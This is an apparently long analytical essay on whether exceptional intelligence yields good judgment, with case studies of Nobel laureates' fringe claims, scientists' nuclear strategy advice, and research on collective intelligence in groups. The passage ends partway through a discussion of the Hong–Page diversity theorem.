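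In 1976 Pauling and the doctor Ewan Cameron reported on 100 patients with advanced cancer who had taken 10,000 milligrams of vitamin C a day, when the recommended allowance was 60. These patients lived three to four times as long as 1,000 others from the same hospital who had not taken it. But according to Lilienfeld and colleagues, the two groups were not comparable in the stage of their cancer or in how well they coped with daily life. If the patients who took vitamin C were healthier to begin with, that alone could explain why they lived longer.

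The Mayo Clinic then ran three double-blind trials, in which neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the vitamin. None of the trials, published between 1979 and 1985, found any benefit. Pauling dismissed the results and, as Ballantyne (2018) recounts in *Epistemic Trespassing*, accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

Makers of vitamin C paid for Pauling's campaign, but he seems to have believed what he said. When he developed cancer in 1991, he had two operations but refused other standard treatments and took high doses of the vitamin instead. His death three years later, at 93, is as poor a test of the treatment as his recovery in the 1940s. Pauling once told a student that he succeeded because "I just have lots of ideas, and throw away the bad ones," but he kept his idea about vitamin C despite good evidence against it.

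### Luc Montagnier and signals from water

Montagnier shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine for discovering HIV. In 2009 he published a paper claiming that DNA from some bacteria and viruses emits electromagnetic waves when highly diluted in water. Lilienfeld and colleagues say that he had founded and edited the journal, and that it accepted the paper within two days.

Luc Montagnier told an interviewer that he still detected a signal at a dilution of 10⁻¹⁸, where by his own calculation no DNA was left. If a test tube starts with a trillion DNA molecules, a sample of the same size at that dilution has about a one in a million chance of containing even one. Either water keeps a trace of molecules that are no longer in it, as homeopaths claim, or the signal comes from something else, such as contamination or electrical noise.

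A blind test could distinguish these explanations. An assistant would prepare ten tubes of diluted DNA and ten of plain water, treat them identically and label them with a code. Someone guessing which ten had contained DNA would get them all right about once in 185,000 attempts, so a perfect score would be hard to dismiss. Without a test like this, the experimenter can too easily treat readings as signals when they come from tubes expected to produce them, and as noise when they don't.

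Montagnier went further, claiming that such waves cause most neurological diseases, that DNA can "teleport" between test tubes and that antibiotics can treat autism. A 2010 headline in *Science* described him as escaping "intellectual terror" to pursue radical ideas in China. Kary Mullis, who won a share of the 1993 chemistry prize for a method of copying DNA that laboratories now use to detect HIV, denied that the virus causes AIDS.

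### Michael Levitt's COVID-19 forecasts

Levitt shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work in computational biology. His claims about COVID-19 are easier to score because several included numbers and dates. On 25 July 2020 he tweeted that the US epidemic would be "done in 4 weeks with a total reported death below 170,000" (reproduced in UnHerd, 2020).

That same week the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2020), which collects predictions from research groups, combined 31 models and forecast about 173,300 deaths by 22 August. The count had passed 170,000 by 17 August, according to KFF Health News' *170,000 People In US Have Died From COVID-19* (2020). On 23 August it stood at 175,651, a figure that WUSF (2020) takes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Hub's weekly figures imply that about 145,000 people had died by the time Levitt posted, so the forecasts compare as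 follows:

| | Total US deaths | Deaths in the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Levitt | below 170,000 | below 25,000 |
| Forecast Hub | 173,300 | about 28,000 |
| Reported | 175,651 | about 31,000 |

Levitt's upper limit for new deaths was about 20 percent too low, while the Hub's forecast was about 8 percent too low. His number was not absurd, because CDC's *Forecasts of COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) gave a range of 168,000 to 182,000, which includes totals just under 170,000.

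Levitt's word "done" was a much bigger mistake. The models forecast between 5,000 and 11,000 deaths in the last of the four weeks alone. Levitt had said that the epidemic would be over when deaths from all causes returned to normal for a week, and that some deaths would still be reported after that. But on 27 August Johns Hopkins University recorded 931 new deaths in 24 hours, according to Medical Xpress's *US surpasses 180,000 virus deaths* (2020), and the official US toll eventually reached 1.1 million.

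His other forecasts also did poorly. In March 2020 he told Israel's prime minister that he would be surprised if the country had ten deaths, and it had thousands. In May he told The Stanford Daily (2020) that if Sweden stopped at 5,000 or 6,000 deaths, that would show it had reached herd immunity. Sweden's count did level off in that range over the summer, but a second wave the next winter took it far higher. The summer lull was a poor test of his theory because other things could also have caused it.

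Levitt's response was more mixed than Pauling's. In Times Higher Education's *‘No regrets’ over Covid scepticism, says Nobelist Michael Levitt* (2023), he regrets the July forecast but says that many of the dead would soon have died anyway and that critics overlook his correct predictions. He also insists that his view will prove closer to the truth than that of the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who warned of 2.2 million deaths. The actual toll of 1.1 million was about six and a half times Levitt's figure of 170,000 and half of Ferguson's. Ferguson's figure also assumed that nobody took preventive measures, so it was not a forecast of the actual toll.

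### Explanations from psychology

In *The Nobel Disease* (2020), Basterfield, Lilienfeld and colleagues collect cases like Pauling's and Montagnier's and suggest several explanations. One is that intelligence tests measure how well people think when they try their hardest, whereas everyday judgment depends on how hard they usually try. A brilliant person who feels certain may see no reason to check whether they are right. This explanation is close to Stanovich's model.

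They also cite Sternberg's proposal that very intelligent people can come to think they know almost everything, or that being smart protects them from mistakes. Creative scientists tend to be more self-confident than their colleagues, which could make this worse. In their longer chapter, the same four psychologists add that clever people may be better at explaining away unwelcome evidence, and that famous scientists attract followers who accept whatever they say.

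Most of this is conjecture. The psychologists partly admit this, for example by saying they know of no systematic evidence that laureates are more narcissistic than other scientists. Fame cannot fully explain the pattern, because Pauling credited vitamins with his recovery 13 years before his first prize. Montagnier was also working on controversial topics by the time he won, according to The Skeptic's *The Nobel Prize-winning scientists who ruined their legacies by staying alive*.

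The two publications also disagree about intelligence. The article says that intelligence is modestly related to avoiding most cognitive biases, while the chapter says that the two are "largely or entirely uncorrelated". The article's version fits the later evidence better, including Stanovich's own. The chapter concludes that intelligence and rationality are largely independent, but no collection of individual cases could establish that, because a correlation also depends on the people who weren't included.

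### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne offers an explanation that does not depend on personality. He defines epistemic trespassing as judging a question in a field where one lacks expertise. Expertise requires both enough of the field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. On this account, Pauling's knowledge of chemical bonds was of little use in determining whether patients lived longer, because that takes skill in designing clinical trials.

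Sometimes it is harder to tell whether a claim falls outside a scientist's field. Montagnier was an expert on viruses, but detecting faint electromagnetic signals is a problem in physics. Levitt knew how to fit curves to data and presumably knew less about how epidemics behave. Ballantyne calls questions like these hybridized, because a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field, and he thinks researchers trespass on them all the time without noticing.

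An expert could defend a confident opinion about another field in three ways: the other field has nothing relevant to offer, evidence from the expert's own field already settles the matter, or skills from one field carry over to the other. Ballantyne expects the last defense to be among the most common and doubts that it usually works. In a 1941 experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than other boys to hit an underwater target after it moved to a new depth, but this was almost the same task as hitting it at the old depth. In a later study, people who had solved a puzzle about treating a tumor failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure.

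Scientists who make claims outside their field can't easily tell whether their skills have carried over, because they have no record of judgments in the new field to check. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition also give reason to doubt that the skills carry over, since practice and feedback in chemistry teach a person little about cancer patients.

Ballantyne recommends learning the other field properly, holding weaker opinions, or working with someone who knows the field. Pauling worked with a doctor, but that did not prevent his error. A collaborator chosen for sharing a theory is unlikely to be its best critic, and Ballantyne concedes that an outsider may not know whether a collaborator represents the field's evidence fairly.

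The economics blogger Noah Smith objects in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that Ballantyne relies on anecdotes followed by conjectures, and asks who gets to decide where one field ends and another begins. Levy and Varley think, in *Mind the guardrails*, that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit, but that they must also know whom to defer to and how. That seems right for Levitt, who was skilled with numbers but gave too little weight to 31 models that predicted the deaths would continue.

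### How much the cases can show

The cases of Pauling, Montagnier and Levitt show that exceptional ability does not guarantee good judgment outside one's field, and one clear case would be enough to show this. They do not show that exceptional ability fails to improve such judgment or makes it worse, because they are not a random sample. The press reports on a laureate who believes in homeopathy, but not on an obscure chemist who does or a laureate who declines to comment on medicine.

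The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson notes in Folkvett's *Nobelprissjukan* (2020) that Basterfield and colleagues name 16 of just over 600 science laureates as endorsing fringe claims. That is 2.7 percent, which he considers low given how common such ideas are among the public. The chapter's longer list has 21, or about 3.5 percent. Neither figure is a true rate, since nobody searched systematically and some laureates may keep odd beliefs to themselves.

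Some of the entries are also doubtful. The chapter lists the physicist Joseph Thomson for his interest in psychic phenomena and his membership of a society that studied them, although the psychologists say that merely entertaining an idea should not count. It also lists Egas Moniz for promoting lobotomy, but he won the Nobel Prize in medicine for that work. Any error was therefore in his own field, and enough experts agreed with him to award him the prize.

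Information about the whole population would be more useful than a longer list. Suppose that 20 percent of the public hold some unfounded belief of this kind, such as a belief in psychic powers or a conspiracy theory, and that there are 600 laureates with an IQ of 145. If a bell curve describes the underlying tendency to believe such things, the number of believing laureates depends on how that tendency correlates with intelligence:

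| Correlation with intelligence | Share of laureates who believe | Number out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 120 |
| −.10 | 13% | 75 |
| −.20 | 7% | 42 |
| −.30 | 3% | 20 |

These hypothetical numbers show how little the list can prove. Even if intelligence cut the rate from 20 to 3 percent, there would still be about 20 laureates to write about. Stanovich's rationality test includes questions on superstition and conspiracy theories, but the strong correlation between its total score and intelligence does not show how closely those beliefs are related to intelligence.

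Willingness to defy a consensus may also help produce discoveries. Suppose that 1,000 scientists each back one unpopular idea, and each idea has a 2 percent chance of being right. About 20 of them will turn out to be right, and some may win prizes. If each of the 20 then backs another unpopular idea with the same odds, about 19 or 20 will be wrong. It will look as if success ruined their judgment, though they are doing exactly what they did before. They may also have learned the wrong lesson from being right once. Real scientists are not all equally likely to be right, but the example shows that a scientist can back a foolish second idea without any decline in judgment.

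To find out whether laureates err more often than comparable scientists, researchers could match each laureate with a scientist of the same age and field who was nominated but never won. They would collect a random sample of each person's public statements on other fields and remove the names. Specialists would then rate each statement against the evidence available when it was made. With 600 people in each group, the study would probably detect a difference between error rates of 3 and 6 percent, but not between 3 and 4 percent. Comparing statements from before and after the prize would show whether fame matters. Laureates and unsuccessful nominees are presumably about equally able, so measuring the effect of ability would also require a group of less accomplished scientists and, ideally, intelligence scores for everyone.

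## Strategic judgments of leading scientists in the nuclear age

Governments asked many physicists and mathematicians how to build nuclear weapons and what to do with them, though the second question was outside their field. Much of their advice survives in dated documents, so we can compare it with what happened.

Scientists' advice on nuclear strategy usually mixes a technical claim about what people can build, a forecast of what will happen, and a value judgment about which risks are worth taking. Someone who wanted the United States to build the hydrogen bomb, for example, might have believed that it would work, that the Soviet Union would build one too, and that keeping up was worth making a future war far deadlier. Events can show whether the first two beliefs were right, but not the third.

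### The Franck Report

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic bomb test, seven scientists on the bomb project in Chicago sent the US government a report on the bomb's political consequences. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against a surprise attack on Japan. It suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first, to improve the chances of an international agreement on nuclear weapons.

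They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts of nuclear power, Soviet physicists had understood their implications by 1940, and a country as large as the Soviet Union was very likely to have uranium. Without an agreement, an arms race would therefore start no later than the morning after the world learned of the bomb. Several of their forecasts are specific enough to check:

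| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. | The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. |
| In ten years, a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT. | The first test, five weeks later, was about that powerful. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1952 was about 500 times as powerful. |
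| The first bombs might not be enough to make Japan give up. | Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, though historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed. |
| Without an agreement, only moving people and industry out of big cities would protect the country. | The United States kept its big cities, and nobody has attacked them with nuclear weapons. |

The first forecast is impressive because officials did much worse. The Soviet test came far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. Spies inside the American project helped the Soviets, so the forecast's accuracy may have been partly luck. But its reasoning was sound and depended mostly on physics and geology, which the scientists knew well.

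Their main strategic claim was that a demonstration would make an agreement more likely. Nobody can test this claim, because the United States bombed Japan without a demonstration first.

### John von Neumann and preventive war

The mathematician John von Neumann helped design the atomic bomb, founded game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and was a pioneer of computing. The physicist Hans Bethe said he had sometimes wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated a species superior to humans. If extreme intelligence ensured good strategic judgment, von Neumann would have had it.

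John von Neumann is often quoted as an advocate of attacking the Soviet Union: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He goes on to say that if the answer is today at five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock. The quotation seems to come from *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in Life magazine, which dates the remark to 1950 but doesn't say who heard it or where. Later writers have made its origin look firmer than it is. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), for instance, says that Life quoted von Neumann in 1950, seven years before the obituary. An essay on the website Bunk points out that he enjoyed provoking people and may have said it for effect.

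The exact words are therefore uncertain, but Blair also describes von Neumann's reasoning. Von Neumann thought the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently. He considered world government inevitable, but impossible while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. So after the Second World War he urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had its own.

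John von Neumann was right that the Soviet Union would get nuclear weapons. But he also said that war with the Russians was only a matter of time, and he was wrong, because the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without such a war. Neither fact settles whether it is acceptable to kill a great many people now to prevent a worse war later, which is a value judgment.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

We can easily judge von Neumann too harshly because we know how the Cold War ended. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning what happened, that it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, is also a risk.

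The peaceful end of the Cold War is only weak evidence that the danger was small. Suppose that in 1950 someone considered two possibilities equally likely: that the risk of nuclear war with the Soviet Union was 10 percent, or that it was 50 percent. Their overall estimate of the risk was therefore 30 percent. The chance of peace was 90 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. After peace, the probability that the lower figure was right is

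0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64 percent.

The person should now put the original risk at 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 50, or about 24 percent, which is only slightly lower than before. But von Neumann's forecast amounted to a claim that war was certain, and peace does refute that. He was overconfident, though his fear of war may have been reasonable.

Nobody can know, either, what would have happened if the United States had attacked the Soviet Union. The war might have ended in a quick Soviet surrender or in the ruin of Europe. A fair assessment of the advice has to rely on what people could know at the time. According to a government strategy paper quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that if a major war broke out in 1950, Soviet forces were ready to begin overrunning most of Western Europe at once. An attack would have guaranteed enormous losses to remove an uncertain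 danger. This is a better argument against von Neumann's advice than the fact that war never came.

### The 1949 dispute over the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which scientists then called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to start fusion in hydrogen and can be far more powerful. Lewis Strauss, a former banker, was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. After the Soviet test, he wrote a memorandum to the other commissioners. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, believed that this memorandum had started the debate over whether to build a hydrogen bomb.

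The commission consulted its panel of scientific advisers under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. None of the eight members at the meeting supported a high-priority program. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave reasons of all three kinds:

- **Technical claims.** Theory could not settle whether a design would work, and only a full test could. The committee still gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem a better than even chance of success within five years.
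- **Forecasts.** Building the bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and it was "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have one within a decade. If they used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs.
- **Value judgments.** Six members thought that the danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that nations pledge not to develop it.

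The United States tested a hydrogen bomb three years later, in November 1952. If "better than even" meant 60 percent, the committee's Brier score is 0.32, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955, both well within the decade, but "by no means certain" rules out so little that the forecast is almost impossible to score. The committee was clearly wrong to see no chance that smaller hydrogen bombs would be an economical alternative to atomic bombs, since these smaller hydrogen bombs later became standard in the American arsenal.

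Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked on the idea during the war, was the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. He had written to Fermi in October 1945 that if the weapon was possible, people could delay it by some years at most but not prevent it. He also thought international control would be more stable if everyone knew the full extent of the danger. Other supporters had military reasons. One 1949 argument, which the State Department later published, was that a hydrogen bomb could miss its target by ten miles or more and still serve its purpose.

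Von Neumann sided with Teller in favor of building the hydrogen bomb. According to Blair, von Neumann's only question was when to start calculating, and he went to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos to begin. Fermi and Rabi, who opposed the bomb, both had Nobel Prizes and knew the physics as well as anyone, so greater ability cannot explain the disagreement.

Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950. Soviet physicists had already begun their own program, which fits Teller's forecast, but nobody tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed. A quarter of a century later, the summary of *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a Scientific American article by the physicist Herbert York, called the committee's opposition "basically correct". Supporters of the bomb can argue that it deterred a war during those years. The peace is compatible with both views, because we can't observe what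 would have happened if the United States had waited.

Hindsight may also change how people describe their own advice. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records that when Oppenheimer was questioned in 1954 about the committee's position, he first said that it could not have been "an unqualified and permanent opposition". His questioner then reminded him that he had signed the statement that "a super bomb should never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that it had opposed the program itself. But he was defending his security clearance, which gave him another reason to make his earlier view sound milder.

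### The design that did not work

Teller was right that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but his first design would not have worked. An atomic bomb was supposed to ignite one end of a long cylinder of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the fusion would then spread along it. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) describes the open questions of whether the fusion would spread down the cylinder and how much tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily, would be needed to start it. In August 1950 the laboratory still could not say whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible.

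That year the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated by hand that the design would need much more tritium than Teller had estimated. Ulam and Fermi then found that the fuel would probably stop burning because it would lose energy faster than it produced it. Early in 1951 Ulam suggested using an atomic bomb to compress the fuel before igniting it, and Teller realized that radiation from the bomb could compress it. The 1952 test used this Teller-Ulam design.

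Outcome bias can therefore make Teller's judgment look better than it was, just as easily as it can make von Neumann's look foolish. Nobody had a design that worked when Teller expressed his confidence in 1949, even though the later successful test seems to vindicate him. The committee made a better forecast, since it allowed for failure and expected that any success would require new ideas. Teller's mistake did limited harm because colleagues could check his physics within months.

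### Von Neumann's advice on missiles

In the 1950s von Neumann also gave the US Air Force good advice. Its program to build a missile that could reach the Soviet Union had stalled by 1954. Study groups he directed examined the main technical obstacles, which Blair lists as guidance, component size and protection from heat. In less than a year von Neumann concluded that the project could succeed. Hydrogen bombs made this more plausible, since a missile with a more powerful warhead doesn't have to be as accurate. The first American missile of this kind, the Atlas, entered service in 1959.

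Blair also tells of a physicist who brought von Neumann a plan several hundred pages long that had taken eight months to prepare. Von Neumann leafed through it, wrote down three numbers and said it wouldn't work. The physicist reached the same conclusion after re-evaluating the plan for two months. An admiring obituary is unlikely to mention quick verdicts that proved wrong, but the evidence that the Atlas succeeded doesn't depend on Blair's stories.

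Von Neumann's success was limited to the technical claim and the forecast that the missile could be ready soon. It does not settle whether missiles made the world safer, since they also cut the warning time for an attack to about half an hour. In the same decade, he wrongly concluded that war was certain. That judgment depended on Soviet intentions, which nobody could test the way engineers could test the separate parts of a missile.

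### Teller and the X-ray laser

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defense that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. One candidate was the X-ray laser, which would use a nuclear explosion to produce intense beams of X-rays. Teller promoted it to senior officials on behalf of a research program at the Livermore weapons laboratory.

In December 1983 Edward Teller told Reagan's science adviser that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze about Super-Excalibur, a more advanced version that had not undergone a nuclear test. He said that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles came into its view.

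Roy Woodruff, who was responsible for the program at Livermore, thought such claims were far too optimistic. He drafted a letter telling Nitze that a weapon like this was "Not impossible, but very unlikely." The laboratory's director preferred that he not send it, though Woodruff later briefed Nitze in person. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, investigated the dispute. According to its report, *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), Woodruff and other laboratory officials had made claims similar to most of those he objected to, and scientists who knew the program disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. A congressman demanded that GAO retract the report, but the agency refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

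The American Physical Society (APS) asked a panel of physicists and engineers to assess beam weapons of all kinds. In *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (1987), Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and their colleagues concluded that scientists had demonstrated an X-ray laser but had not shown that they could make a militarily useful one. Most of the crucial elements of a beam weapon system needed to improve by several powers of ten. The panel estimated that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to make an informed decision about whether such weapons could work.

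The estimate had able critics. In *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, argued with the panel's two leaders over whether the estimate was too pessimistic. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, objected in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* that the panel had not substantiated its timescale.

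No country has deployed an X-ray laser weapon, so the panel's caution has held up much better than Teller's optimism. Teller had made his forecast conditional on at least moderate support and "considerable luck", and GAO notes that the laboratory never received the funding its estimates assumed. But conditions like these make a forecast hard to refute, and Teller had also called the laser ready for engineering when basic physics questions were open. George Miller, who later held Woodruff's position, told GAO in 1988 that it still wasn't ready.

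Nuclear weapons physics was Teller's own field, so lack of expertise can't explain this failure. Unlike in 1950, a few months of calculation could not settle whether the idea would work. The answer depended on rare and expensive underground tests, and much of the evidence was secret, so fewer people could challenge him.

### Did less brilliant officials judge better?

The government's judgment on preventive war was better than von Neumann's. The Joint Chiefs' estimate comes from NSC-68, a strategy paper written for Truman in 1950. The National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68* includes war among four possible courses of action but recommends building up the strength of the United States and its allies instead. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, one reason preventive war was never seriously considered was the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less of an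 adventurer than Hitler. Kennan had specialized in the Soviet Union for years, so he had more relevant knowledge than von Neumann, whatever their relative intelligence.

But brilliant scientists were not alone in considering preventive war. Major General Orville Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter in 1950 that if given the order he could "break up Russia’s five A-bomb nests in a week" (quoted in History News Network's *Quote of the Day*, 2006). The historian Gentile describes preventive war as a widespread notion that influenced postwar military planning but conflicted with a strong American ideal of never striking first. Officials who rejected it may therefore have had different values from von Neumann's without being better forecasters.

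Officials were also further off than the Chicago scientists about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb, a question on which the scientists had the relevant knowledge. Neither group judged better on every question, and nobody gave them intelligence tests. The scientists were all exceptionally able, so their disagreements are also weak evidence of how much ability helps, a problem known as restriction of range.

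Like the Nobel laureates' fringe claims, these famous episodes are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that extreme intelligence doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence about strategy. They also suggest, though with few cases, that brilliant people gave their best advice when they knew the relevant facts well and colleagues could soon check the advice.

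## Whether groups of more intelligent people judge better

A group can correct a brilliant member's mistakes. Teller's colleagues, for example, found the flaw in his first hydrogen bomb design by redoing the calculations. But colleagues can only do this if they don't make the same mistake. Raising the ability of everyone in a group may therefore improve its judgment less than one would expect, especially if the members think alike.

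### Collective intelligence

Collective intelligence is a group's general ability to perform many different tasks. The best-known evidence for it comes from Woolley, Chabris and colleagues' *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They thought of uses for a brick, solved matrix puzzles, discussed a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, as Spearman had found for individuals, with an average correlation of .28. The researchers scored each group on what the tasks had in common, and this score correlated at .52 with how well the group then played checkers against a computer.

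The members' own intelligence only weakly predicted the group score. When the researchers added a second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the score correlated at .15 with the members' average intelligence and at .19 with that of the most intelligent member. It correlated at .26 with social sensitivity, measured by a test of reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to score lower, with a correlation of −.41 between the score and how unevenly members took turns, though only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded who was speaking.

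These figures don't establish that social skill matters more than intelligence. With fewer than 200 groups, each correlation has a margin of error of about .15, so the difference between .15 and .26 could easily be due to chance.

The experiments also provide little evidence about groups of very intelligent people, because the researchers formed the groups at random. If IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, the average IQ of random groups of three has a standard deviation of 15 / √3, or about 8.7 points. A group of three people with IQs of 130 would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, which almost never happens by chance, so the weak correlations describe differences among fairly ordinary groups.

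### The dispute over members' IQ

In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In three studies with 312 people, members' individual IQs accounted for around 80 percent of the differences in group intelligence (a correlation of about .89). Turn-taking and the other social factors had no reliable relationship with group intelligence. However, the studies included only 106 groups, and the 80 percent presumably refers to a latent variable rather than raw scores.

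In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalyzed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. One of their objections was that task scores were not consistent enough with each other.

Some arithmetic shows why the evidence for a factor can look stronger than it is. In Woolley and colleagues' first study, the first factor accounted for 43 percent of the variance, which is typical of intelligence tests. But if five tasks all correlate with each other at .28, the first factor accounts for

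(1 + 4 × .28) / 5 ≈ 42 percent

of the variance. It would account for 20 percent even if the tasks had nothing in common, because there are only five factors to divide the variance between. A stricter method that Woolley and colleagues also used, which counts only the variance that tasks share, gave 31 percent.

A total score on five such tasks has a reliability of about .66. Random error therefore helps to explain why members' intelligence looked unimportant, but it can't explain the whole disagreement between the two sides. Even if the individual intelligence test had a reliability of only .80, a true correlation of .89 would still produce an observed correlation of about .65, far above .15.

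*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined the available studies. Group scores correlated at .26 with performance on separate tasks such as the checkers game, while members' average IQ correlated at only .06 (range of uncertainty −.08 to .20). This seems to favor Woolley and colleagues, but about 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect these relationships reliably. Worryingly, every independent attempt to reproduce the factor failed at least partly, while every attempt involving Woolley or her co-authors succeeded.

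Members of the original team found a general factor in online groups that could communicate only by text (*Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*). Barlow and Dennis, who were independent of that team, did not find one in their own text-based groups (*‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, LSE Business Review, 2017).

The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim, Woolley and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. The way members worked together predicted this factor best, followed by their individual skill. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that the way members worked together was about twice as important as their skill.

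This comparison may understate the effect of ability. More able people may find it easier to divide up a task and to see which member is best at each part. If so, some of the benefit of working together well comes from the members' ability, but it will be counted as an effect of group process in a model that has ability and group process as separate predictors.

### A later test, and why the results differ

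Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, tested 105 pairs of Australian psychology students using only tasks with one correct answer. The pairs solved Raven's puzzles, answered seven questions like the bat-and-ball problem, and chose DVD players that met a customer's stated requirements. The pairs' general scores correlated at .65 with their members' average individual Raven's scores. Social sensitivity also helped, but less than intelligence or confidence, and equal turn-taking made no difference.

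The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In Woolley and colleagues' first study, the most intelligent member's score correlated at .33 with how well the group solved matrix puzzles, but at −.04 with how well it planned the shopping trip. A researcher who includes more puzzles will therefore find that intelligence matters more. Blanchard and colleagues used Raven's puzzles to test both individuals and pairs, so their .65 partly reflects skill at one kind of test.

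Group size may also matter, since two people need less coordination than five. The samples were small too. With 40 groups, a correlation of .19 could reflect a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly .50.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that the social sensitivity test that uses photographs of eyes partly measures vocabulary, so some of its correlation with group performance may come from intelligence. They used a different test of emotion perception and still found a benefit. But an independent study, *High-performing teams*, found that collective intelligence was not significantly related to social sensitivity, turn-taking or the proportion of women.

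Outside this dispute, the evidence is more consistent. Rowe and colleagues report that three earlier meta-analyses of teams found an average correlation of .28 between members' average IQ and team performance. This correlation is modest, and similar in size to the one between intelligence and individual forecasting accuracy. It seems a better guide than either .06 or .89, although team performance covers much more than judgment.

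### Why similar errors matter

None of these studies measured whether the members of a group made the same mistakes. To see why this matters, consider a group that estimates a number by averaging its members' estimates. The following identity always holds:

group's squared error = members' average squared error − variance of their estimates.

To prove this, we write each member's error as the difference between their estimate and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. When we square these errors and average them over the members, we get the variance of the estimates, the group's squared error, and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the members' differences from their own average add up to zero.

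Two teams of three estimate a quantity whose true value is 50:

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 40, 55, 70 | 58, 60, 62 |
| Members' average squared error | 175 | 102.7 |
| Variance of the estimates | 150 | 2.7 |
| Group's estimate | 55 | 60 |
| Group's squared error | 25 | 100 |

The second team is less accurate than the first, even though its members are more accurate individually. All three overestimate by about the same amount, so averaging removes almost none of their error. In the first team, one member's underestimate offsets much of the others' overestimates. The second team may also feel more certain, because its members nearly agree.

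Disagreement helps a group only when it makes the members' errors cancel. If the second team's estimates had been 48, 60 and 72, their variance would have risen to 96, but the members' average squared error would have risen to 196, and the group would still have been off by 10.

Pooling judgments can help a good deal when errors cancel out. FORRT, which keeps records of replications, lists a 2019 study in which groups of six online workers had an average collective IQ one standard deviation above the population mean. Some of that difference may have been due to the workers' individual intelligence, if they were already brighter than average.

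### Can diversity beat ability?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that people often summarize as "diversity trumps ability". It is about problem solvers who search for the best of many solutions. Each starts from some solution and improves it until they get stuck. In a group, the next member takes over, and the group stops only when nobody can improve the solution.

In a small example of the theorem, a problem has four solutions, worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 points. Ann reaches 40 from anywhere except 30, where she gets stuck. Bob gets stuck at 10 and 20 but can get from 30 to 40. Over the four possible starting points, Ann averages 37.5 points and Bob 27.5. Ten copies of Ann also average 37.5, because they all get stuck in the same place. Ann and Bob together always reach 40.

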